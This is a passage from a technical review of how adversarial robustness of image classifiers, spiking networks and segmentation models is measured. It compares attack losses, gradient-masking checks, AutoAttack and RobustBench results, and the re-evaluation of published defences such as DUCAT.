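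The tester checks for missing and noisy gradients on a small sample before running the full attack, since either would make that run worthless. The next three checks use the results of the full run. If none of them explains a failure, the tester runs the attack with an unlimited budget.

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) could discard a successful attack, because it returned the last image on the search path even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

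None of the indicators was triggered in two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network. But unlimited attacks failed on some images for all six recently published defences they took from RobustBench or an official code repository. The number of such images doesn't show how far a robustness figure is from the truth. A network trained with the MMA method had the fewest, two out of ten, but in Yu and colleagues' results an MMA network's accuracy was about eight points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may find more errors even when no indicator is triggered.

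### Automatic detection in Auto-ART

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tests a screening tool that looks for gradient masking before the more computationally intensive attacks begin. The tool combines several signals, including the size of the gradient and the gap between white-box and black-box attacks. It detected 11 of 12 known cases of masking (92%), but with so few cases, the reported 95% confidence interval is wide, from 64% to 100%.

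Even that range may be optimistic, because Talluri chose the main threshold using the same 12 cases. Talluri also reports no false-alarm rate. The tool flagged two of ten RobustBench networks, one of which was trained with fast adversarial training. In Yu and Xu's tests of what appears to be the same network, PGD with cross-entropy overstated accuracy by only about 2.5 points, so that flag may have been a false alarm.

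Auto-ART calls its main signal FOSC, but the formula is the average length of the input gradient, with no term for the budget. The signal raises a warning when the gradient is large, so a network whose gradients had vanished would score zero and pass this part of the test. Used alone, the signal detected 75% of the known cases.

### Surrogate gradients in spiking networks

No layer of a spiking neural network has a useful gradient. Each neuron adds up its inputs over time and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The derivative of that output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Attackers replace it with a smooth function called a surrogate gradient, much as in BPDA. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven such functions, which change the gradient calculation but not the network's predictions. The choice greatly affected attack success,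 and the worst function varied between experiments.

In the chain rule above, a surrogate loss changes the weights on the logit gradients, while a surrogate gradient changes the logit gradients themselves. A surrogate loss has a true gradient, so a small enough step along that gradient raises the surrogate loss. A step along a surrogate gradient may lower the loss, however small the step is. FOSC computed from a surrogate gradient can therefore be zero when the real loss could still rise.

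One common surrogate gradient, for a neuron whose total is u above the threshold, is

g(u) = α / (2 · [1 + (παu/2)²])

A large α makes g narrower and closer to the true derivative, but neurons away from the threshold contribute almost nothing to the gradient. At u = 0.5, raising α from 2 to 20 reduces g from 0.29 to 0.04. A small α lets more neurons contribute but makes the gradient less accurate.

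Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjust α during the attack in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, published at CVPR 2026. Each neuron's α is roughly a constant divided by the recent average of |u|, so neurons that stay near the threshold get a sharper function. They combine this with SA-PGD, a version of PGD that uses momentum and adapts each pixel's step.

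On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SA-PGD succeeded on 75.11% of images with the surrogate gradient from training, 84.04% with the best fixed α and 88.44% with an adaptive α. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from tuning a single fixed value of α. On a network with a different type of neuron, the success rate rose from 78.62% to 98.56%.

A better search helped only when the gradient was good enough. Replacing Auto-PGD with SA-PGD raised attack success by 4.38 points with the adaptive surrogate, but lowered it by 0.27 points with the surrogate used in training. Wang and colleagues found that success was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps, even with the adaptive surrogate.

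## What loss is needed when an error is defined differently?

The losses described so far suit a network that makes one prediction per image, where the class with the highest logit is the final answer. Some systems convert the network's prediction into a different answer, reject suspicious images, or make a separate prediction for every pixel. To test these systems, the tester needs a loss that is high when the whole system makes an error, which may not coincide with a change in the network's top output.

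In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found that many published evaluations used inconsistent losses, so even a perfect search could end on an image the defence handled correctly. Cross-entropy has this problem in Robey and colleagues' two-coordinate example, where the margin loss fixes it. The margin loss can have it too if the system changes the network's answer afterwards.

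### Dummy-class defences

Adversarial training normally teaches a network to give an altered image the same label as the original. This makes the network more robust but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that this requirement is too strict. They trained four CIFAR-10 networks by different methods and found that, for more than 80% of test images, PGD fooled either all four or none. They concluded that keeping the original label is the wrong goal for many altered images, although this result could also mean that some images are close to a class boundary.

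Their defence, DUCAT, gives a network with K classes another K outputs, one "dummy" class for each real class. The dummy for class y is numbered y + K. Late in training, an unaltered image of a cat gets a label that is 75% cat and 25% dummy cat, while an altered one gets the label dummy cat. When the finished system predicts dummy cat, it outputs cat instead.

The ordinary condition for a successful attack ignores this conversion:

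ordinary condition: max over i ≠ y of z_i > z_y

correct condition: max over i ∉ {y, y + K} of z_i > max(z_y, z_{y+K})

The margin for each condition is the left side minus the right side. The table uses invented logits for an image of a cat. It leaves out dummy dog and dummy truck, which score lower than the real classes.

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Truck | Ordinary margin | Correct margin | Final answer |
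|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | cat |
| After a standard attack | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +2.2 | −1.7 | cat |
| After an attack on both cat outputs | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 | +0.7 | +0.5 | dog |

The standard attack easily satisfies the ordinary condition, but the system still outputs "cat". Better optimisation of the ordinary margin wouldn't help, because that margin is higher in the second row than in the third, where the error is.

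### The Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, attack the true class and its dummy together. Their loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

DAWA loss = α · cross-entropy(z/Δ, y) + (1 − α) · cross-entropy(z/Δ, y + K)

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_{y+K})))

Here Δ is the gap between the top two logits, as in MIFPE. The attack treats α and Δ as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. The constant c controls how sharply the weight moves to whichever of the two classes is ahead. With c = 2, α is 0.88 for the original image in the table. After the standard attack it is 0.01, so 99% of the weight goes to lowering dummy cat. DAWA also checks at every step whether the final answer is wrong, and stops only when it is.

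The value of c matters because each cross-entropy still treats the other cat output as a wrong class and pushes it up. If c equals 1/Δ, the gradient is the same as that of −log(p_y + p_{y+K}), with probabilities computed from the scaled logits, so the loss always pushes both outputs down. If c is very large, α is almost exactly 0 or 1, and the loss lowers the leading cat output while raising the other. This may explain why Yu and colleagues found the attack strongest at moderate values of c (about 2 for one network) and weaker at c = 100.

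They tested DAWA on networks that combined DUCAT with three forms of adversarial training, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The standard form, "PGD-AT", trains on images altered by PGD. The 1,000-step version adds targeted attacks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, and its first column of results comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Data | Training | No dummies, AutoAttack | DUCAT, AutoAttack | DUCAT, DAWA, 100 steps | DUCAT, DAWA, 1,000 steps |
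|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 46.74 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 46.70 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | 47.72 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 25.02 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 25.00 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency-AT | 25.39 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

On CIFAR-10, DAWA lowered the robust accuracy of the PGD-AT network with DUCAT from 58.61% to 29.52%, which is 17 points below the figure for PGD-AT without dummy classes. The two networks were tested with different attacks, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because attacks that have since beaten AutoAttack on ordinary networks have mostly done so by fractions of a point. DUCAT raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.92% to 88.81%, so it seems to have exchanged robustness for accuracy, which is the trade-off it was supposed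 to relieve.

The DAWA paper gives two sets of figures for this defence and dataset. Those above are from its main results table, but an early chart shows 56.80% for AutoAttack, 35.60% for DAWA with 100 steps and 26.42% with 1,000. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The table's figures for AutoAttack, plain PGD and unaltered images exactly match the averages that Wang and colleagues published for three training runs of a ResNet-18. Yu and colleagues probably copied those averages, and the chart may show a single network that they tested themselves.

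The drop from AutoAttack to the longer DAWA attack is about 29 points in the table and 30 in the chart, so both support the main finding. The benefit of the longer attack is less certain because it is 2.5 points in the table and 9.2 in the chart.

The results for the other losses fit this explanation. MIFPE uses the same scaling and search settings as DAWA but attacks only the true class. It left the PGD-AT network with 65.14% accuracy, compared with 73.03% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The margin loss in Carlini and Wagner's attack raises the score of only the runner-up class, which on a network like this is often the dummy class, whereas MIFPE also raises the scores of some of the real wrong classes. MIFPE left accuracy about 8 to 20 points lower than Carlini and Wagner's attack on four of the six networks, though the two were close on the MART networks.

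A simpler way to test these defences may be to treat the K values max(z_k, z_{k+K}) as the logits of an ordinary network and run any standard attack on them, since the final answer is always the class k with the highest such value. Yu and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for this version. Those results would show how much of the 29-point drop comes from using the correct condition and how much from DAWA's particular loss.

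### Custom attacks or a fixed test?

Wang and colleagues argue that a white-box attacker knows the network, its gradients and its training data, but shouldn't know which dummy belongs to which class, because the conversion happens outside the network and a designer could shuffle the dummies. Shuffling would give little protection, since an attacker could run PGD on a few cats and see which dummy's output rises. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about it within the threat model. By that definition, the attacker may use the conversion rule.

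Wang and colleagues considered that a targeted attack might get around the dummy classes. They ran ten steps of PGD towards one randomly chosen real class, and the PGD-AT network with DUCAT kept 70.23% accuracy, compared with 65.10% under untargeted PGD. They concluded that untargeted attacks were the greater danger. But a single random target is a weak test of any network. The network without dummy classes kept 73.02% accuracy under the targeted attack, compared with 51.81% under untargeted PGD. A MultiTargeted attack would have been a better check.

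In their tests, DUCAT appeared to raise robust accuracy by 13 points under untargeted PGD but lowered it by almost three points under the targeted attack.

Tramèr and colleagues report that this pattern is common. They examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them using existing techniques. The designers had already tested almost all of these defences with some form of adaptive attack, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues instead read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might fail, wrote a loss to target that weakness, and revised it after each attempt. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

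Several of the 13 defences try to detect altered images, so an attack on them succeeds only if it causes a wrong prediction without being detected. Tramèr and colleagues found that one method works against many such defences. The attacker picks a real image from another class, then alters the test image until some hidden layer gives nearly the same output for both. The later layers then receive nearly the same input for both images, so they are likely to predict the same class, and a detector that relies on those layers is likely to accept the altered image.

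The main argument for a fixed test is that it makes results comparable. Yu and colleagues describe the period before AutoAttack as an evaluation crisis, with inflated claims that nobody could compare. A custom attack takes skill and effort, so one defence may have a lower figure than another only because someone spent longer attacking it. AutoAttack has no settings to tune for each network, so it tests every defence in the same way.

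But a fixed test compares systems fairly only if they share its definition of an error. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-AT network with DUCAT scored 12 points higher than the one without it, but this ranking was wrong, and DAWA reversed it.

A tester can use both kinds of attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and keeping the most successful one for each image, so adding a custom attack can lower the figure from the fixed test but not raise it. They compare a final adaptive attack to testing a model on unseen data. If the designers change the defence in response, the old result no longer counts and someone has to attack the new version.

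### When every pixel is a prediction

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for example to separate road from pavement in a street scene. The usual measures allow for partly correct results. One of them, pixel accuracy, is the share of pixels that the network labels correctly. To lower it as far as possible, an attacker has to find one small change to the image that causes errors at as many pixels as possible, often out of more than 100,000.

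Early attacks on segmentation networks ran PGD on the average cross-entropy over all pixels. They were slow and weak, and according to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), they misled researchers into believing that segmentation networks were inherently more robust than classifiers.

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking segmentation because a pixel's loss keeps growing after the network gets that pixel wrong. The gradient pushes down the true class's logit with strength 1 − p_y, which is greatest at pixels the network already gets confidently wrong, where the attacker has nothing left to gain. This does little harm in ordinary classification because the tester stops at the first error. In segmentation, the wrong pixels stay in the sum, so their gradients affect the direction of each step along with those of the pixels that are still correct.

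Several attacks change how much each pixel contributes:

- *SegPGD* (2022) splits the loss into one part for correct pixels and one for wrong pixels. It starts with all the weight on the correct pixels and gradually brings in the wrong ones.
- CosPGD, by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, weights each pixel by how similar the network's output is before and after the attack, so it favours pixels that have changed little.
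- Masked cross-entropy leaves out every pixel that the network already gets wrong. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use it in SEA, an ensemble of attacks.
- SEA also uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Its gradient shrinks to zero as p_y does.
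- TsallisPGD uses a family of losses with an adjustable constant, q.

The Jensen-Shannon loss for a pixel simplifies to a function of p_y alone:

Jensen-Shannon loss = log 2 + ½ · [p_y log p_y − (1 + p_y) log(1 + p_y)]

The Tsallis loss is

Tsallis loss = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

The loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 1, and equals 1 − p_y at q = 0. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^(1−q), so a lower q shifts weight towards pixels that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The gradient with respect to the true class's logit is largest in magnitude at p_y = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.5 for q = 0 and 0.75 for q = −2.

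The next table shows how these losses would divide their push on the true classes' logits among three invented pixels.

| Loss | Wrong, p_y = 0.01 | Barely correct, p_y = 0.55 | Confidently correct, p_y = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66% | 30% | 3% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 14% | 76% | 10% |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 3% | 81% | 16% |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0% | 64% | 36% |

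Two thirds of the cross-entropy gradient goes to a pixel that is already misclassified. The other losses in the table correct this by rescaling each pixel's cross-entropy gradient. Rescaling doesn't change how the gradient is split among the wrong classes within each pixel, so cross-entropy's other weakness remains.

### How much the reweighting helps

Croce et al. and Matyasko et al. both used 300 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255 to attack what appears to be the same adversarially trained network on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The table gives pixel accuracy as a percentage, which is 92.7% without an attack.

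| Attack | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 53.1 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 34.6 |
| SegPGD | 45.3 | 35.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7 |
| SEA ensemble | 28.1 | – |

Matyasko and colleagues gave every loss the same search, with Auto-PGD's step-size rule and a further improvement from SEA, so the differences within their column, up to 22 points, come from the loss. Masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon have nearly the same results in both columns, but CosPGD does 22 points better in the second. Most of its apparent weakness in the first column probably came from its search settings. With those settings, it did worse than plain cross-entropy does with a good search.

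The choice of loss matters less at small budgets. At a budget of 4/255, all six attacks that Matyasko and colleagues compared left between 88.7% and 89.2% of this network's pixels correct, and masked cross-entropy was the weakest. Few pixels are wrong there, so little of the cross-entropy gradient comes from pixels that are already misclassified.

TsallisPGD raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. No fixed q was best everywhere, so Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates, using separate validation images. It left the lowest pixel accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in 16 of 21 combinations of network and budget. It often beat masked cross-entropy only narrowly, and sometimes did worse. On a robust network for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, it left 4.1% of pixels correct at a budget of 1/255, while masked cross-entropy left 2.7%.

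Matyasko and colleagues don't compare it directly with the full SEA ensemble, whose figure in the table is lower. Their tests also suggest combining attacks helps. On the Pascal VOC network at 12/255, the best fixed q left 31.5% of pixels correct, while keeping the best result from several values of q left 27.2%.

### Attacking a different measure

Researchers also judge segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the tester counts the pixels that have that class in both the prediction and the true map, then divides by the number that have it in either. The mIoU is the average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

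An attacker can't optimise mIoU one image at a time, because testers usually compute it over the whole test set. Croce and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives for a class, then

TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right side is the accuracy on pixels that truly belong to the class. Averaging it over classes gives each correct pixel of class y a weight proportional to 1/N_y, where N_y is the number of pixels in that class. The attack applies this weight to masked cross-entropy, with N_y counted on the training set.

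Suppose a test set has 9,900 pixels of sky and 100 of bicycle, and the network classifies them all correctly. An attack that makes every bicycle pixel wrong lowers pixel accuracy by one percentage point but the bound on mIoU by 50.

On the Pascal VOC network at 12/255, adding the weight to masked cross-entropy lowered mIoU from 10.3% to 6.7% but raised pixel accuracy from 31.5% to 36.9%. Neither loss is stronger in general, so SEA runs both.

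## How have published robustness figures changed under stronger tests?

A trained network's true robustness is fixed, so when its measured robust accuracy falls on the same images and budget, the test has improved. The best-documented case is a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for clean and altered images. A public leaderboard listed its accuracy under attack as 56.53%, and in 2019 Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 53.07%.

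### Two networks, seven attacks

The table shows accuracies, in per cent, for the TRADES network at a budget of 0.031 and for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The rows run from weaker to stronger attacks, not strictly by date, since the FAB figures were already the best known when Gowal and colleagues ran their tests.

| Attack | Steps per image | TRADES | Mądry |
|---|---|---|---|
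| Leaderboard test | 1,000 (TRADES), 200 (Mądry) | 56.53 | 45.21 |
| Tuned PGD, same cost | 1,000 (TRADES), 200 (Mądry) | 54.05 | 45.18 |
| Tuned PGD, long | 180,000 | 53.70 | 44.51 |
| FAB | – | 53.44 | 44.51 |
| MultiTargeted | 180,000 | 53.07 | 44.05 |
| MultiTargeted plus margin loss | 200,000 | 53.07 | 44.03 |
| AutoAttack (2020) | 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | 53.08 | 44.04 |

Most of the fall in robust accuracy on TRADES, 2.48 of the 3.46 points, came from tuning PGD and dividing the same 1,000 steps among 20 restarts. Yu and Xu's later tests suggest that the search and the loss contributed about equally. Using only 100 steps, with momentum and a shrinking step size, they measured robust accuracy of 55.21% with cross-entropy and 53.94% with the margin loss.

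The long PGD test found only 35 more errors among the 10,000 test images. FAB, which searches for the nearest error instead of the highest loss, found 26 more. MultiTargeted found 63 more errors than the long PGD test in the same number of steps. When Gowal and colleagues counted every error found by any of their three attacks, accuracy fell only to 53.05%.

On Mądry and colleagues' network, tuning with the same amount of computation made almost no difference. The long test lowered measured accuracy by 0.67 points, and separate searches for each class lowered it by another 0.46. Adding the margin loss as a tenth objective took 11% more computation and found two more errors.

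AutoAttack matched the best earlier attack to within one image on both networks, using about a hundredth of the gradient steps. The TRADES figure has hardly changed since, and in 2023 Yu and Xu still listed 53.08% as the lowest known accuracy. Ma and colleagues reported 52.51%, but with a budget of 8/255, about 1% larger than 0.031. The network loses on average about one point of accuracy for every 0.001 of budget, so the larger budget alone could account for about 0.4 points of the difference.

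Published starting points also vary. Croce and Hein give 47.04% as the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, so their table shows AutoAttack lowering it by 3.00 points. The drop is 1.17 points when measured from the leaderboard figure. Mądry's group released two versions of the network, which may explain some of the difference.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs its attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

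1. Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
2. Targeted APGD on the DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, also with 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, with one run of up to 5,000 queries.

Because each attack skips the images that earlier ones have fooled, a robust network takes longer to test than a weak one.

FAB, short for "Fast Adaptive Boundary", looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step it treats the logits as linear, which makes the boundary between two classes flat, and finds the nearest point on that boundary. The untargeted version first picks the class whose boundary seems closest. FAB then moves to a weighted average of two points, one based on the current image and one based on the original, to keep the search near the original. After finding an error, it records the distance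 and moves part of the way back towards the original image to look for a closer error.

For the toy image, the smallest such change is 0.075, as worked out earlier. The tester counts an error if the smallest change found is within the budget. FAB doesn't climb a surrogate loss or use softmax, so large logits don't erase its gradient. However, it still depends on the gradients of the logits.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It starts from a random perturbation within the budget, then repeatedly picks a random square of the image and alters the perturbation there, keeping the alteration only if the loss improves. The squares shrink during the run, so early alterations are broad and later ones refine them. Square Attack can still fail if the loss is misleading, because the loss determines which alterations it keeps.

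### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent defence papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks, about a quarter of the total, and more than 30 points for eight. Talluri's description of the overestimate as more than ten points "in most cases" doesn't match these results.

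The one exception was a network whose designers had already tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack measured 52.84%.

Some of the smaller drops may be partly due to sampling error, because a few of the original papers tested only a subset of the images. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is too small to explain a drop of 30 points.

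The table shows which attacks exposed the larger overestimates, and includes TRADES for comparison. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent. Most networks are named after the researchers who proposed the defence. All are for CIFAR-10 except the last, which is for MNIST.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
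| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang, ResNet-110 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Mustafa | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Chan | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
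| Jang (MNIST) | 94.61 | 94.05 | 93.56 | 94.74 | 88.00 | 87.99 |

Eleven of the 13 large drops appear in Croce and Hein's main results, and they have different causes. For seven of them, including the adversarial interpolation, Wang and Zhang, and Pang networks, APGD on cross-entropy left accuracy close to or above the reported figure, so a better step-size rule wouldn't have exposed those overestimates. Targeted APGD on DLR left accuracy 14 to 89 points lower than APGD on cross-entropy. It also took nine times as many steps and changed both the loss and the target, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Croce and Hein's untargeted DLR result for the adversarial interpolation network, 49.40%, suggests the loss accounted for roughly two thirds of the difference there and targeting for the rest.

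For three others, including the Mustafa and Chan networks, APGD on cross-entropy alone lowered accuracy by 13 to 34 points. The original tests had missed errors that a better search could find with the usual loss.

The Xiao defence makes the classifier discontinuous, so its gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. FAB left the classifier's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean images, so it found no additional errors. Square Attack lowered the accuracy to 20.44%.

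Croce and Hein compared each of the four attacks in the ensemble with the best of them on the same network, and every attack fell well short of the best on at least one network. The largest shortfall was 89 points for APGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted APGD on DLR.

The ensemble can also find more errors than its best member, because attacks that find similar numbers of errors may succeed on different images. Its margin over the best member was 0.02 points on the TRADES network and 2.17 points on the Wang and Zhang network.

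On MNIST, Square Attack found the most errors on eight of the nine networks and tied for the most on the ninth. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, and the gradient-based attacks probably missed errors on those eight networks. On the Jang network, they missed at least 5.5 percentage points of error.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on six networks with random components. For three of the six networks, APGD averaged 20 gradients at each step, and they left out FAB because it returns points so close to the boundary that a small random variation can undo the error. Accuracy fell below the reported figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. For the network JEM-10, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. Cross-entropy found more errors than DLR in every test, so DLR isn't always the better choice.

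### When the order changes

Weak tests overstated some networks' accuracy more than others', so they also ranked the networks incorrectly. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. Four of the five networks with the highest reported accuracy scored below Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. The highest reported figure was 68.7%, for adversarial interpolation, but under AutoAttack that network scored almost eight points lower than Mądry's.

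Gowal and colleagues had seen a milder case on ImageNet. They compared a ResNet-152 with a version that has extra layers to remove noise from its internal signals. Cihang Xie and colleagues had trained both against attacks that aim at a random wrong class. At a budget of 16/255, the denoising version measured as more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two measured as equally robust under MultiTargeted with the same amount of computation.

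Gowal and colleagues suggest that an attack can reach fewer wrong classes on the denoising network, and ordinary PGD misses the most errors when few wrong classes are reachable. They add that their result doesn't necessarily contradict Xie's. Xie's group measured how often an attack reaches a randomly chosen class, and a network can resist such attacks better while just as many of its images can still be misclassified as at least one wrong class.

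Changing the attack can also shrink one training method's lead over another without reversing it. In their tests of SDM, Liu and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with three variants: HAT, LOAT and MART, which gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lower rates mean more robust networks. The last column is the rate for standard adversarial training minus the rate for MART.

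| Attack | Standard | MART | HAT | LOAT | MART's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 | 46.91 | 45.10 | 8.08 |
| APGD | 57.28 | 49.37 | 47.66 | 45.96 | 7.91 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 56.28 | 53.70 | 50.63 | 49.28 | 2.58 |
| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 | 52.92 | 51.04 | 4.36 |
| AutoAttack | 58.70 | 55.10 | 53.24 | 51.39 | 3.60 |
| AutoAttack with SDM | 59.02 | 55.35 | 53.78 | 51.80 | 3.67 |

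The four training methods ranked in the same order under all six attacks, but PGD missed more errors on the MART network than on the standard one. SDM's success rate was higher than PGD's by 5.96 points on MART and 2.24 points on the standard network, so MART's lead over the standard network fell from 8.08 points under PGD to 4.36 under SDM.

The loss is a likely reason. Carlini and Wagner's attack also found over five points more errors than PGD on MART, but slightly fewer on the standard network. APGD, which improves the step size, barely changed MART's lead over the standard network. An attack can also shrink the lead by missing errors on the standard network, so a smaller lead isn't necessarily more accurate. AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD was the strongest attack on both networks, and it gave MART a lead of 3.67 points, less than half its lead under PGD.

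These success rates appear to include images that the network gets wrong without any attack. In a separate ImageNet table, Liu and colleagues report "success rates" of 21% to 49% with no attack. The CIFAR-10 rates are shares of the whole dataset. PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on 54.71% of it, and PGD alone succeeded on another 1.84%, which adds up to the 56.55% reported for PGD.

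A success rate of this kind is 100% minus robust accuracy, so MART's lead in the table is also its lead in robust accuracy. But some papers count successes only among images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and those rates aren't comparable with these. The difference matters most for inaccurate networks. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet results, SDM has a success rate of 99.25% on CLIP-ViT-B/32, a network without adversarial training. The network gets 48.76% of the images wrong before the attack, so the attack caused about 50 points of that rate.

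Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the attack's success rate by an average of 0.41 points across eight CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. SDM alone had a success rate 0.25 points lower on average than the original AutoAttack and used 15% to 20% as much computation.

### RobustBench and the fixed test today

RobustBench turned the AutoAttack re-evaluation into a permanent leaderboard, where each network has a clean accuracy and an accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust networks on it:

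| Data and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The leader for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget was a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues. It reached 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 table had 59.53% at the same budget, so the best result on this test has risen by almost 16 points. The gain would appear less than half as large if measured from 68.7%, the highest figure a defence paper had reported by 2020.

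AutoAttack's later stages take most of its computing time, but on many networks they find almost no further errors. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each stage adds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using three robust networks from RobustBench and a sparse ResNet-18 whose defence relies on obfuscated gradients. The first four rows give the success rate in per cent after each stage at 8/255, with random starting points. The last two give the average number of forward and backward passes per image.

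| | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 65.6 |
| After targeted APGD | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 76.7 |
| After FAB | 32.2 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 76.7 |
| After Square Attack | 32.2 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 86.3 |
| Passes, first two stages | 1,440 | 1,260 | 1,261 | 610 |
| Passes, all four stages | 6,683 | 5,791 | 5,746 | 1,766 |

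On the three robust networks, FAB and Square Attack together found one extra error in 3,000 images, and they took 77% of the running time on the WideResNet. FAB runs only on the images that both forms of APGD have failed on, so the low count doesn't show that FAB is weak. In the 2020 tests, FAB alone came within about half a point of targeted APGD on most ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

Melis and colleagues question whether the last two stages are worth running on networks without obfuscated gradients. But a tester may not know in advance whether a network has them. On the sparse ResNet-18, Square Attack found 9.6 percentage points of errors that the earlier attacks had missed.

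A compromise that saves computation would be to try Square Attack on a small sample first. About 233 of the 1,000 images tested on the sparse ResNet-18 survived the first three stages, and Square Attack succeeded on about 96 of those (41%). A trial on 20 random survivors would almost certainly have found at least one error. A network with milder masking would need a larger sample.

Shorter versions of the test can give slightly higher figures than the RobustBench leaderboard. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) retested several RobustBench networks and measured 74.1% for one by Bartoldson and colleagues. The AutoAttack figure for what appears to be the same network is 73.71%. A difference of 0.4 points can matter when comparing the result with RobustBench, but it hardly matters within a table that uses the same attack for every network.

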